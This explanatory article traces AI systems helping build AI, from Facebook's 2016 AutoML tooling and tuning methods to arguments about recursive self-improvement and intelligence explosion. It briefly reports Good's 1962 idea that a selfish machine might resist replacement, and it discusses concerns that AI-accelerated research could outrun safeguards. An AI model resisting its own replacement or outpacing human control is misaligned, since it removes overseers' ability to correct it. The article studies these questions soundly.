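# AI systems that help build AI systems: recursive self-improvement from early 2016 to 2026

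## What does it mean for AI to help build AI?

Automating AI research means handing over work on artificial intelligence to AI systems. At the modest end, software tests settings for a small image classifier overnight. At the far end, AI systems would do all the research and engineering behind their successors, with nobody directing them. A related idea is recursive self-improvement, in which an improved system helps make the next improvement and gets better at making improvements. The statistician I. J. Good gave that idea its classic form in 1965. For decades afterwards, people mostly speculated about it, while engineers built tools, such as those Facebook described in 2016, for the routine parts of the work.

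By late 2026, AI systems were doing much more of the work of building AI. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of November 2026 describes AI companies using agents, which are language models that work towards a goal in steps by running code and using tools. These agents write code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. The Institute worries that if AI makes AI research faster, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has measured them or built safeguards.

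### How people build a learned model

A photo classifier is a program that assigns a photograph one of a few dozen labels, such as "dog", "meal" or "receipt". Developers write a program with many adjustable numbers, feed it examples, and run a procedure that changes the numbers until most of its answers are right, so nobody has to write rules for what a dog looks like. The finished program is a learned model, and the work of producing it and keeping it running is machine learning engineering.

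The developers first collect photographs, say 50,000 of them, remove duplicates and pay people to label each one correctly. They then divide the photographs into three sets. About 40,000 go into the training set, and a few thousand form a validation set for comparing versions of the model. The rest form a held-out test set, which isn't used until the developers have finished improving the model. Preparing the data takes a lot of human labour but little computing power.

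Next comes the architecture, the arrangement of layers and connections in the neural network. A photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers for the colour and brightness of each pixel. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, which are adjustable numbers. It then adds up the products, applies a simple curve to each sum and passes the results on. The last layer gives a probability for every label.

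The learning algorithm turns the data into a trained model. It has two main parts. One is the loss, a number for how wrong the network is. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.11 and a probability of 0.5 costs about 0.69. The other part is the update rule, which in its simplest form is

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

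Here w is a weight, L is the loss, and the last term is the slope of the loss as that weight changes. Each weight changes slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The size of the change depends on η, the learning rate. The learning rate is a typical hyperparameter, which is a setting that somebody chooses before training, unlike the weights, which are found during training.

A training run repeats the update many times. With batches of 100 photographs, one pass through the training set takes 400 updates, and 25 passes take 10,000. People have little to do during the run, but it takes computing power and time. Spending more money can shorten the run only so far, because each update starts from the weights that the previous one left. Then the developers test the model and, if they are satisfied, deploy it. Once deployed, the app needs computing power for every picture it sorts, and engineers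 have to watch for new kinds of photograph that the old data did not cover.

No theory gives the best settings in advance for a new set of photographs, so the developers find them by trial and error. They guess, train the network, check the validation score, change something and train again. If the learning rate is too high, the weights swing around without settling; if it is too low, the run ends before the network has learned much. Five hyperparameters with four plausible values each give 4⁵ = 1,024 versions, and at an hour per run a single processor would need about six weeks to try them all.

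Software can take over this loop. A tuner picks a combination, starts a run, reads the score and uses the scores so far to pick the next combination. Engineers call such software AutoML, for automated machine learning. It saves human time, often by using more computing power. It can only return designs from its search space, the set of designs it can express. If the developers offer it a range of learning rates and three architectures, it will return some combination of those, but not a new update rule, however long it runs. The score on the held-out test is the one to trust, because the winner of a thousand trials won partly by luck.

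Large language models go through broadly the same stages at a vastly greater scale, and trial runs again use more computing power than the final run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used about 90 per cent of its research computing power for trial runs and other training that did not directly shape a released model. Final training runs used the other 10 per cent. The paper also cites a separate estimate that researchers' salaries make up around a third of the cost of training a model. An AI assistant that saves researchers' time therefore reduces salary costs, but it may increase computing costs if it proposes more experiments than the available chips can run.

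### Good's argument of 1965

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. "There would then unquestionably be an ...", which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Quotations often omit this condition, but Connolly, Althaus and Skipper include it in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*. Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's *All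 quotes from Irving John Good's*.

Good (1962) described the idea in more detail in an earlier paper, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He supposed that the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, and that going from there to a machine with that of a baby, and then of a baby Newton, would be mainly a matter of expense. People could educate the baby Newton machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He added that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a better model, but its owners could avoid this problem by letting it improve itself. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

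His claim about the result was milder than the word "explosion" suggests. By "explosive" he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", not growth without limit. He also allowed that machines might reach a limit and end up "merely fantastically useful" for translation, finding information and uninspired poetry, though he thought this unlikely. An associate editor of the book raised a separate doubt in a note, that some problems might take even a very good artificial intelligence a very long time.

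Good's argument depends on machines inventing new design principles. In the abstract of his 1965 paper, he wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", but he declined to forecast the design of its successors, asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" A machine that only adjusted the settings of existing designs would not be inventing in this sense.

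Even if Good's machine could be built, the fact that a better designer can produce a better machine doesn't establish how much better it would be, or how soon it would arrive. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) called the missing assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers saw several ways it could fail. There might be an upper limit to intelligence, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. Returns might also diminish, so that a 10 per cent gain in one generation leads to 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The total gain would then level off at about 21 per cent, so there would be no intelligence explosion even though each machine was better than its designer, as Good said.

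The choice of scale makes this harder to settle. Chalmers pointed out that if the argument succeeds on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one. The thesis therefore needs a scale that people have independent reason to care about, such as how well a system does science.

Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", which he illustrates with a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and that the designers are programs running on those same computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the whole infinite series finishes in four years. Chalmers notes that physical limits would stop the series at some point. The calculation also assumes that every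 part of the work speeds up with the designers. If each cycle includes even one month of waiting that faster thinking cannot shorten, the infinite series would never finish.

Good's 1965 argument began with a machine more intelligent than any human. Chalmers noted that the process could in principle begin with a less capable system, as long as it could make a significantly better one that could do the same. He thought it unclear whether a system below human level could do this. That possibility matters more now than in 1965, because the AI systems that do research today have reached human level one kind of task at a time.

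### Four claims under one name

People who talk about AI building AI may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

- Assistance: AI systems do some of the work of AI research.
- Full automation: AI systems do all of it.
- Compounding: each improvement makes the next one easier to get.
- Self-sustaining acceleration: progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs, such as staff or computing power.

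The photo tuner meets the claim of assistance, since it runs trials that a developer would otherwise have run by hand, but it meets none of the other claims. The automation is far from full, because people still gathered the photographs, chose the labels, set the limits of the search and put the result on phones. The gains also don't compound. Suppose tuning raises the classifier's accuracy from 91% to 93%. The classifier is now better at telling dogs from receipts, but that doesn't help the tuner choose a learning rate, so the tuner is no better at its next job. It has already found the good settings, so a second round on the same photographs will probably gain less, and progress will slow if the staff and processors stay the same.

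Gains would compound only if the system being improved did at least part of the improving. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) accordingly defines recursive self-improvement as turning gains in a system into a stronger capacity to produce further gains. Repeated optimisation is not enough to establish this, so a thousand nights of tuning photo classifiers would not qualify. A tool that rewrote its own search method and then searched better might qualify.

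The AI Security Institute uses "recursive self-improvement" differently. Its primer reserves the term for the full automation of AI research, with no human intervention needed, and calls the growing delegation of research work "AI R&D automation". Press usage is similar. In *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, Scribner (2026) describes it to Axios readers as a model's ability to build better versions of itself without human guidance. Both definitions concern who does the work and leave open whether the work accelerates. The AI Security Institute says explicitly that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

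Cunningham and colleagues set aside the term "recursive self-improvement" after finding that writers used it for full automation, for feedback that speeds things up, and for any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include almost every technology ever made. They define four terms instead. A feedback loop exists when a system's outputs later become its inputs, and AI has had such loops for a long time. "R&D automatability" is the point at which AI can, on its own, make technological improvements that at least match those of human researchers at equal cost. Self-sustaining acceleration has the meaning given above, and whether it happens depends on how strongly gains in capability feed back into research. An intelligence explosion, in their strict sense, means capabilities going to infinity in finite time. No physical process could do that, so most writers use the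 phrase more loosely, in a sense closer to Good's, to mean machines far surpassing human level in a short time.

The same laboratory can meet one definition and not the other. If AI systems did all the work in a laboratory without human intervention, but each new model brought half the gain of the last, this would be recursive self-improvement by the Institute's definition but not self-sustaining acceleration by the economists' definition. In another laboratory, a hundred researchers could still choose the questions while agents did the rest, and the rate of progress could rise every year without the laboratory hiring anyone or buying chips. Its progress would be accelerating, but it would not meet the Institute's definition because people would still be needed. Automatability is distinct from both. A company might own AI systems that could replace its researchers at the same cost, but keep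 the researchers because regulation requires it or because organisations change slowly.

The words about outside inputs matter most when someone points to how fast AI has improved. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that total staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the total stock of chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. With that growth, laboratories would expect much better models every year even if their AI tools contributed nothing.

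## What could AI systems do to help build AI in early 2016?

In early 2016, software could run thousands of training experiments a day, search through hyperparameters, and use the results of earlier searches to choose good starting points for new ones. People still decided what a model should predict, supplied its data, and wrote the algorithms the software chose from. That spring Facebook described such a system, which it called an "automated machine learning engineer". University researchers had also published search methods for such tools.

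### Facebook's Flow, AutoML and Asimo

Facebook relied on machine learning models to order the posts in each person's News Feed, choose adverts, catch spam and translate posts. The company had few specialists to build them. Of its 13,000 employees, about 50 worked in its basic research group and about 100 in its applied machine learning team, according to Higginbotham (2016) in *Inside Facebook’s Biggest Artificial Intelligence Project Ever*.

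Cade Metz reported on the work in Wired in May 2016. The companies he covered named two bottlenecks: a shortage of experts and the need for a lot of costly trial and error to build a model. Feurer, Klein and Hutter (2016) likewise wrote in *Contest Winner* that novices found it very hard to apply machine learning effectively, despite its successes in vision and speech. Facebook said an engineer might need hundreds of experiments to find one useful new feature or set of hyperparameters. A feature is a piece of information the model receives as input, such as how often someone has clicked on a friend's posts.

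Hussein Mehanna, who directed Facebook's Core Machine Learning group, joined the company in 2012 as the original developer of its machine learning platform for adverts, according to his biography at MLconf, a machine learning conference. He later called the company's 2012 platform "a snowball of complexity" in a talk reported by the trade site Dataversity. Facebook began rebuilding its tools in late 2014, and the result was FBLearner Flow.

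While working on personalised content, the company had noticed that the largest gains in accuracy often came from quick experiments, better features and tuning, rather than from fundamentally different algorithms. If that is right, a tool that can only tune is still very useful. But the observation came from products that already had working algorithms and enormous amounts of data, so it can't be used to judge how much a new algorithm would help elsewhere.

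In Flow, an engineer writes a workflow, a pipeline for one job, from smaller steps called operators. Facebook's example uses a classic set of flower measurements. The first operator puts 80 per cent of the flowers into a training set and the rest into an evaluation set. The second trains a decision tree, a model that sorts flowers through a series of yes-or-no questions. The third measures the tree's errors on the evaluation set, and the fourth predicts the species of unlabelled flowers. Flow works out in advance which operators depend on which results. The last two both use the trained tree but not each other's results, so Flow can run them at the same time on different machines.

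Flow also generates a form from the workflow's list of inputs, so other engineers can run the workflow on different data without writing interface code. It keeps a searchable record of every run. Fewer than 150 people had written workflows, but more than a quarter of Facebook's engineers used the platform.

Metz reported that Facebook trained and tested about 300,000 models each month. Facebook's own post counts more than 500,000 workflow runs in April 2016, on a cluster of thousands of machines. The two figures may be compatible, since a run is not necessarily one trained model. Later that year, Facebook's *New experiences with AI* reported more than 1.2 million models a month and said the company was running twice as many experiments as six months earlier.

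Facebook had once released a new model about every 60 days, and by May 2016 it was releasing several a week. If "several" means three, that is about 150 a year instead of six. People could get models into use much faster, but the number of releases doesn't measure how much better each model was. More people were also building models, and some of the increase in releases must have come from the extra engineers and machines. Higginbotham reported that about 750 engineers in 40 product teams were using Flow in March 2016, and Facebook hoped to reach 1,000 engineers by the end of June.

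AutoML, the second layer, learned from past results which algorithms and settings were likely to work. For example, if hundreds of earlier click-prediction models did best with a learning rate near 0.01, a search for a new one could start there and use its trials to test other settings. Facebook also used machines that would otherwise have been idle to run large sweeps, which train the same model under many combinations of settings. The company said that, at its scale, a 1 per cent improvement in accuracy across many models could make a meaningful difference to users.

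The third layer, Asimo, produced improved versions of existing models. Mehanna told Metz that it "cannot yet invent a new AI algorithm". Facebook's engineering post on Flow doesn't mention Asimo, so Asimo's workings are much less clear than Flow's. Flow's library illustrates the limit Mehanna described. It held neural networks, logistic regression, boosted decision trees and a few other standard methods, and a person had to write any method that was missing.

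Facebook's engineers had also proposed automating the release of updated models. In *Machine Learning Model Tracking Platform*, a patent application that Facebook filed in April 2015, Bowers, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), including Mehanna, complained that developers had to update models by hand. Their proposed software copies the model in use, waits for enough new data, retrains the copy and compares the two on the same test. If the copy's scores pass a set threshold, the software can put it into service automatically. If a model goes wrong, the software can restore the last one that worked.

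The cycle can repeat indefinitely, but each round only fits the weights to newer data and leaves the retraining procedure as people wrote it, so it only slightly resembles the self-improving machines that Good imagined. Patent applications cover arrangements that a company may never build, so this one isn't evidence that Facebook released models automatically.

Mike Schroepfer, Facebook's chief technology officer, expected people to stay "in the decision loop". He told Higginbotham that he found it hard to believe machines could work out what other people want. He also said AI was extending what his engineers could do, not replacing them. Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, doubted that a general platform would work. He thought nearly every large company had made the mistake of building one, then discovered that each product needed something different.

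Facebook said that by late 2016 nearly 70 per cent of Flow's users were not AI experts, which is evidence against Moore's argument. But Mehanna agreed with part of Moore's premise. He told MLconf that changing the data changes the problem completely, so results on academic datasets carry over poorly to industry. Flow also covered only part of machine learning engineering. In its early days it was largely for training models and managing experiments, according to TWIML, a podcast and events company that had talked with a Facebook engineering manager.

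### How Bayesian optimisation picks the next trial

The simplest searches learn nothing from their own results. Grid search works through every combination on a list, and random search draws combinations by chance. Bayesian optimisation uses the scores so far to decide what to try next, which is worth the trouble when each trial takes hours. It works like this:

1. Train the model with a few different combinations of settings and record the validation scores.
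2. Fit a second, cheaper model that predicts the score from the settings. For any untried combination it gives a predicted score and a measure of how uncertain that prediction is.
3. Use those two numbers to work out how much each untried combination can be expected to improve on the best score so far.
4. Train with the most promising combination, add its score to the record, and go back to step 2 until the time or money runs out.

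The usual quantity in step 3 is the expected improvement. Let f be the best score so far, m the predicted score of a candidate, and s the standard deviation of that prediction. Then

EI = (m − f)Φ(z) + sφ(z), with z = (m − f)/s

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area under the curve to the left of z, which is also the predicted chance that the candidate beats f.

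The formula averages the improvement over every score the trial might return. For a score of y, the improvement is y − f when y is above f and zero otherwise, because a bad trial doesn't erase the earlier best. If y is written as m + su, where u follows the standard bell curve, then y is above f whenever u is greater than −z. Averaging (m − f) + su over those cases, and counting the rest as zero, gives the formula's two terms. The first depends on the predicted gain, and the second grows with the uncertainty.

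Suppose the best accuracy so far is 0.90 and there are two candidates.

| Candidate | Predicted accuracy, m | Uncertainty, s | z | Chance of beating 0.90 | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.905 | 0.005 | 1 | 84% | 0.0054 |
| B | 0.895 | 0.03 | −0.17 | 43% | 0.0096 |

For A the sum is 0.005 × 0.841 + 0.005 × 0.242, or about 0.0054. For B it is −0.005 × 0.434 + 0.03 × 0.393, or about 0.0096, so the search tries B first even though its expected score is lower. A will probably bring a small gain. B more likely than not will bring no gain, but a result one standard deviation better than predicted would be 0.925.

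If B scores 0.91, f rises to 0.91 and A's expected improvement drops to about 0.0004, assuming the prediction for A doesn't change, so A is hardly worth trying. If B scores 0.87, f stays at 0.90 and A is still worth trying. The rule scores a candidate only by the improvement expected from the next trial, so it ignores the value of information that would help later trials.

Several kinds of model can make the predictions in step 2. A Gaussian process assumes that similar settings give similar scores, so its uncertainty is small near combinations the search has tried and larger farther away. A random forest is a collection of decision trees whose disagreement can measure its uncertainty. Gaussian processes work best with a few numerical settings, while random forests work better with many settings, particularly when some are choices such as which algorithm to use. Without extra assumptions,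 the time to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of trials, so doubling the trials makes fitting take eight times as long.

By 2016, Bayesian optimisation had beaten random search on several benchmarks. But Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), reviewing earlier work in *Hyperband*, noted that the standard versions did only about as well as random search on problems with many hyperparameters. With dozens of settings, almost every combination is far from any the search has tried, so the method has little data for predicting how well that combination will perform.

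Companies were already buying and building such tools. In 2015, Twitter bought Whetlab, a start-up that offered Bayesian optimisation as a service. Microsoft's researchers called their way of designing neural networks "human-assisted search". A researcher picked a promising arrangement of layers, software ran through similar ones, and the researcher studied the results before deciding where to look next. Bayesian optimisation makes that decision with a formula. Researchers soon left more of these decisions to software, an approach called neural architecture search.

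### Hyperband and early stopping

Hyperband, which Li and colleagues first posted in March 2016, picks a model's settings at random and saves time by dropping bad ones early. It builds on an older method called successive halving, which trains many versions briefly, discards the worse half, trains the rest for longer, and repeats until one is left. By default, Hyperband keeps only the best third each time.

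A search might start with 81 random combinations of settings for the photo classifier and allow each at most 81 passes through the training data. Every version gets one pass. The best 27 then get three passes each, the best nine get nine, the best three get 27, and the last one gets the full 81. Each of the five stages uses 81 passes, for a total of 405. Training all 81 versions to the end would take 6,561 passes, about 16 times as many.

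Early scores can be misleading because a good version may start slowly. One with a low learning rate, for example, can look terrible after one pass and win after 50. Testing many versions briefly works better if early scores are informative; otherwise, it is better to train a few for a long time. Because nobody knows beforehand which is the case, Hyperband divides training about equally among several policies. In this example, one round starts with 81 versions at one pass each, another with 34 versions at three passes each, and so on down to five versions that all get the full 81 passes.

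In their tests on neural networks and other models, Li and colleagues found Hyperband 5 to 30 times faster than popular Bayesian optimisation methods. So in early 2016, a method that chose settings at random could beat methods that used predictions to choose them, just by spending less time on settings that performed badly. Hyperband did not model why a setting worked, and it carried nothing over from one search to the next problem.

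### Auto-sklearn and learning from earlier tasks

Auto-sklearn, which a group at the University of Freiburg built, did carry something over from one problem to the next. It automated more than the learning rate and its neighbours. Given a table of data with labels, it chose how to clean the data, how to transform the features, which learning algorithm to use, and how to set that algorithm's hyperparameters. Feurer, Klein and colleagues, in *Efficient and Robust Automated Machine Learning*, described it in 2015. They treated all of this as a single search, because which algorithm looks best depends on how well somebody has tuned each one. The aim was to find the algorithm A and settings λ that minimise

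(1/K) · Σ L(A with λ, training part i, validation part i)

where L is the loss and the sum runs over K different ways of splitting the same data into a training part and a validation part. Averaging over several splits makes it harder for a candidate to win through one lucky split.

The search space contained 15 classification algorithms, 14 ways of transforming features and 4 ways of preparing data, with 110 hyperparameters between them. Most of these hyperparameters matter only some of the time. A decision tree's settings, for instance, have no effect if the search picks a different algorithm.

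Bayesian optimisation starts slowly in a space that large, since the first few dozen trials are close to guesses. Feurer and colleagues gave it a better start by doing a lot of work in advance:

- They collected 140 datasets and searched for good settings on each one for 24 hours.
- For every dataset they recorded 38 simple measurements, such as the number of examples, the number of classes and how lopsided the values were.
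- When a new dataset arrived, the software took the same measurements and found the 25 most similar datasets in the collection.
- It tried the stored settings from those 25 first, and Bayesian optimisation continued from the results.

This resembles what an experienced engineer does with a new table of data, though the engineer may also know what the columns mean. Auto-sklearn also kept the models that other searches discard and combined them into a weighted group of up to 50, counting repeats. The group's joint predictions were usually better than those of the best single model.

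To test the head start fairly, Feurer and colleagues removed each dataset from the collection before using it as the new problem. Each search had one hour of processor time. The head start greatly improved results from the first configuration the software tried. The advantage shrank over the hour, and on some datasets the version without the head start caught up, so the earlier tasks mostly saved time.

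They also compared a plain version of the system, without the head start or the grouping, with Auto-WEKA, an earlier tool built on a different software library. On 21 datasets, the plain version did significantly better on six, tied on 12 and lost on three. In more than half of Auto-WEKA's runs on those three, the best algorithm it chose was missing from auto-sklearn's library, so auto-sklearn couldn't choose it until somebody added it.

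The ChaLearn AutoML challenge publicly tested such systems in 2015 and 2016. It had six rounds, each with five new datasets. Teams submitted code that had to train models and make predictions with no human help, usually within 20 minutes per dataset on an eight-core machine. Auto-sklearn won the automatic track in the first phase. It also came third in the track for human participants, where experts could guide it and use weeks of processor time. By August 2016, Feurer and colleagues had reported that it won the challenge.

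The organisers then held a game in which people tried to beat auto-sklearn on one dataset by choosing the settings themselves. Nobody succeeded, including the software's designers. One dataset is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the others. When people had fixed the list of options and the score to maximise, software could already match or beat them at choosing from the list.

The challenge left out much of the work of building AI. The organisers had already turned text, images and video into tables of numbers, so contestants didn't have to collect data or decide how to represent it. The datasets were under 200 megabytes. Auto-sklearn didn't cover modern deep learning, which Feurer and colleagues named as an obvious next step. Its results are therefore little evidence of how well software could have designed the large neural networks then driving progress in vision and speech.

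### Why the tuner did not improve the tuner

Each new dataset could add another possible starting point to Auto-sklearn's collection of old results, and Facebook's AutoML had far more experiments to draw on. The results of one search became inputs to the next, so this is a feedback loop in Cunningham and colleagues' broad sense of the term.

But such a loop could add only a little. Suppose a search from scratch needs 50 trials to find good settings. A perfect collection of past results would cut that to one trial, and more experience couldn't reduce it further. The final settings would be about the same as before, because past results help a tuner find the best design in its search space sooner but don't add better designs to that space.

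The search also never changed its own design. People had chosen the 38 measurements, the number of neighbours (25), the method for picking the next trial and the list of algorithms. Like the better photo classifier, a News Feed model that ranked posts more accurately did not improve the tuner.

Someone could have used a tuner to tune itself. It might have tried different ways of measuring how similar two datasets are, scored each one by how well the resulting tuner did on other problems, and kept the best. This would have taken a lot of computation. If one search takes an hour and the test covers 140 datasets, a single trial of a new tuner takes 140 hours of processor time. The tuner would also still have been choosing among parts that people had written, unless somebody gave it a much wider search space.

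Tuners improved after 2016 because people redesigned them. *Hyperband* had pointed out that its early stopping would work with any way of choosing settings, and researchers later combined it with Bayesian optimisation. *Hyperparameter optimization in deep multi-target prediction* (2022) explains that the combined method begins with random settings, then switches to those with the highest expected improvement once it has enough results. The chip maker NVIDIA still offers this method in its tuning software.

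Facebook, now called Meta, has since automated some of the work of improving the code that runs training. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026) reports that an agent raised training throughput for one ads model by more than 25 per cent by optimising kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. Faster training also makes later experiments cheaper to run.

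## Where did people in 2016 think it would lead?

The tuners of early 2016 did not get better at improving themselves. Writers who thought an intelligence explosion was possible were thinking of later systems that could do AI research. They and their critics disagreed about whether each improvement would make the next easier or harder to find. Companies such as Facebook had more immediate goals.

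### Yudkowsky on reinvesting intelligence

Good had argued that a better machine would design a still better one, but he had not worked out how much better. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated this as a question about investment. An AI system can invest its thinking in getting more or faster computers or in finding better algorithms, and the outcome depends on how much ability to think it gains for a given amount invested.

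He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started in Chicago in December 1942. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces by splitting uranium atoms. The number of neutrons grows exponentially if k is above 1 and dies away if it is below. The Chicago reactor reached a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. The physicists shut it down after 28 minutes, when 14 doublings had multiplied the level by about 16,000.

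The doublings took that long only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late. With the same k and no late neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the speed of growth depends on both the return and the length of each round. For an AI system, rewriting software could be a quick round, while building a chip factory would be a slow one. Yudkowsky used the reactor to explain the idea, not as evidence about AI.

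He then described three possible outcomes. In one, an intelligence "fizzle", k is below 1. Suppose a system's ability is the base-10 logarithm of the work that goes into it, so a million units of work give an ability of 6. If the system adds 6 units of work to designing its successor, the successor's ability is log(1,000,006), or about 6.0000026, and later versions gain even less. In a fizzle, millions of copies of a brilliant mathematician would achieve only a little more than one copy, and AI would cost too much to replace most skilled people.

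In "combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it seems to have been for the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades. One AI system would contribute only a tiny part of progress in computer science, so growth would speed up gradually as AI did more of the world's work. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who had predicted that the world economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year.

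In an "explosion", k is well above 1 and the rounds are short. Yudkowsky's evidence came partly from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains had not become exponentially harder to find. People have also never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI system could rewrite its software or buy more hardware. In a footnote, he called the evolutionary comparison heavily oversimplified. It is also indirect, because natural selection and programmers search for improvements in very different ways. Yudkowsky defended the explosion case but called the size of the return an open problem and doubted that anyone could calculate it precisely.

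### Bostrom's ratio of effort to difficulty

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to his chapter on speed, summarises his model in one line:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving a system, whoever supplies it. Recalcitrance is how much effort each improvement takes.

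Suppose a system scores 10 on some agreed scale of intelligence, and raising the score by one point takes 10 units of effort. A team of people who supply 10 units a year will raise it by one point a year. If the system does the work instead, and supplies as many units a year as its score, it also starts out gaining one point a year, but its effort grows as its score rises. How fast the score then rises depends on recalcitrance, which is how much effort each further point takes.

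| Who does the work | Recalcitrance | Score after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Stays at 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
| The system | Stays at 10 | 16.5 | 27.2 | 73.9 |
| The system | Doubles when the score doubles | 15 | 20 | 30 |
| The system | Quadruples when the score doubles | 14.1 | 17.3 | 22.4 |
| The system | Halves when the score doubles | 20 | Infinite | – |

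Therefore, if improvement gets harder at the same rate as the system gets better, a system that does all its own research can improve no faster than one that people work on. If the difficulty grows faster than that, progress slows down. In the last row, the formula gives an infinite score after ten years, which no physical system could reach.

In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) analysed the ratio in the same way. He wrongly objected that Bostrom never considered recalcitrance rising with intelligence. Bostrom's book points out that people often make the easiest improvements first, and that some improvements make later ones easier. Benthall fairly complained that Bostrom gave no units for any of the quantities. Without units, the ratio can be used to show which assumptions lead to an explosion, but not to forecast one.

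Bostrom thought progress would be fast because the effort put into improving AI would grow and the difficulty of improving it, which he called recalcitrance, might be low. A system near human level would attract money and researchers, and after a point he called the crossover, most of its improvement would come from its own work. Recalcitrance might be low if a single missing insight had been holding everything back, or if the system could quickly buy more hardware or learn from everything on the internet. He concluded that the step from human level to far beyond it would probably take between minutes and years, though he did not exclude decades.

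*Superintelligence 6* disputes the assumption that the crossover would be close. If Google's staff spent 0.5 per cent of their working time on searches, making search 10 per cent faster would save them 0.05 per cent of their working time. The next improvement would arrive 1.0005 times as fast, so the feedback would take a very long time to matter. A company would need to supply most of what its own work depends on before such gains became large. A commenter on the guide also doubted the assumption, because developers would probably have used up the easy gains from hardware and reading on the way to human level.

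### Yampolskiy's types and limits

In *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software* (2015), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, distinguished recursive self-improvement from other ways software can change itself. Some software changes its own code without getting any better, such as a virus that rewrites itself to escape detection. Other software improves its settings or parts but keeps the same basic algorithm, and its gains soon shrink. Yampolskiy reserved the word "recursive" for software that could repeatedly replace its algorithm with a fundamentally different one and get better at designing the next version each time.

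His example of shrinking gains is a program that makes other programs run faster. If somebody applies it to its own code, it might speed itself up by 20 per cent the first time, 3 per cent the second time and soon not at all, for a total of about 24 per cent. The program gets faster but its methods stay the same, so it soon runs out of things to fix. Tools like auto-sklearn, which never changed their own design, were even further from recursive self-improvement.

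Yampolskiy knew of no working software that met his definition. But he credited Jürgen Schmidhuber with the first concrete algorithms for such software, starting with a 1987 thesis, and Sepp Hochreiter with a 2001 neural network that learned an excellent learning algorithm. That network worked only on quadratic functions, a very small class of problems.

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, collected reasons why recursive self-improvement might stop. Physics limits how much any computer can calculate. Some problems, such as the game of checkers, have a perfect solution that more intelligence can't improve, and others have no solution at all. These limits don't determine how fast a system could approach them.

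The practical obstacles he described could do more to slow the early rounds of self-improvement. A redesigned system might play better chess and worse poker, so it would be hard to tell whether the change was an improvement. Nobody knew how to test for intelligence greater than the tester's own. Small bugs, harmless at first, could also build up across versions until something important failed.

Yampolskiy also sketched a proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. He argued that if a program can rewrite itself into one that solves a problem, then it could already solve that problem and has not improved. This treats everything a program might become able to do as something it can already do, which would also mean that a child who will one day learn calculus can do calculus now. Even if one accepts this definition of ability, the proof has no bearing on how quickly the new abilities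 appear.

In the end he thought the limits were probably very far away, leaving "plenty of room for improvement at the top". A process that eventually stopped could still produce something people would regard as superintelligent.

### Walsh's six arguments

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (February 2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh argued against an intelligence explosion. He expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, but he doubted that machines would redesign themselves so that their intelligence grew exponentially and soon exceeded ours by orders of magnitude. An argument against that outcome might still allow AI to speed up AI research for years before levelling off, so each of his six arguments is worth testing against both possibilities.

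People who expect an explosion often point to the speed of computers. Walsh answered that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. He was right that running a weak system faster doesn't give it new abilities, so speed alone is not enough for an explosion. But acceleration is still possible, because a system that can already do useful research would do more of it at ten times the speed, unless it had to wait for experiments. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) adds that better ways of representing problems could improve the quality of a machine's thinking as well as its speed.

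Walsh also objected to treating human intelligence as a tipping point. Copernicus and Darwin had shown that humans are less special than they thought, and he saw no reason why growth should take off once machines passed human intelligence. One reply is that people design AI, so a machine that matches them could help design it too. Walsh thought this reply assumed what it had to prove, that people are clever enough to build a machine that can start the process. He accepted that some other level of intelligence might be a tipping point, so his objection is about where a take-off would begin and doesn't rule out acceleration or an explosion.

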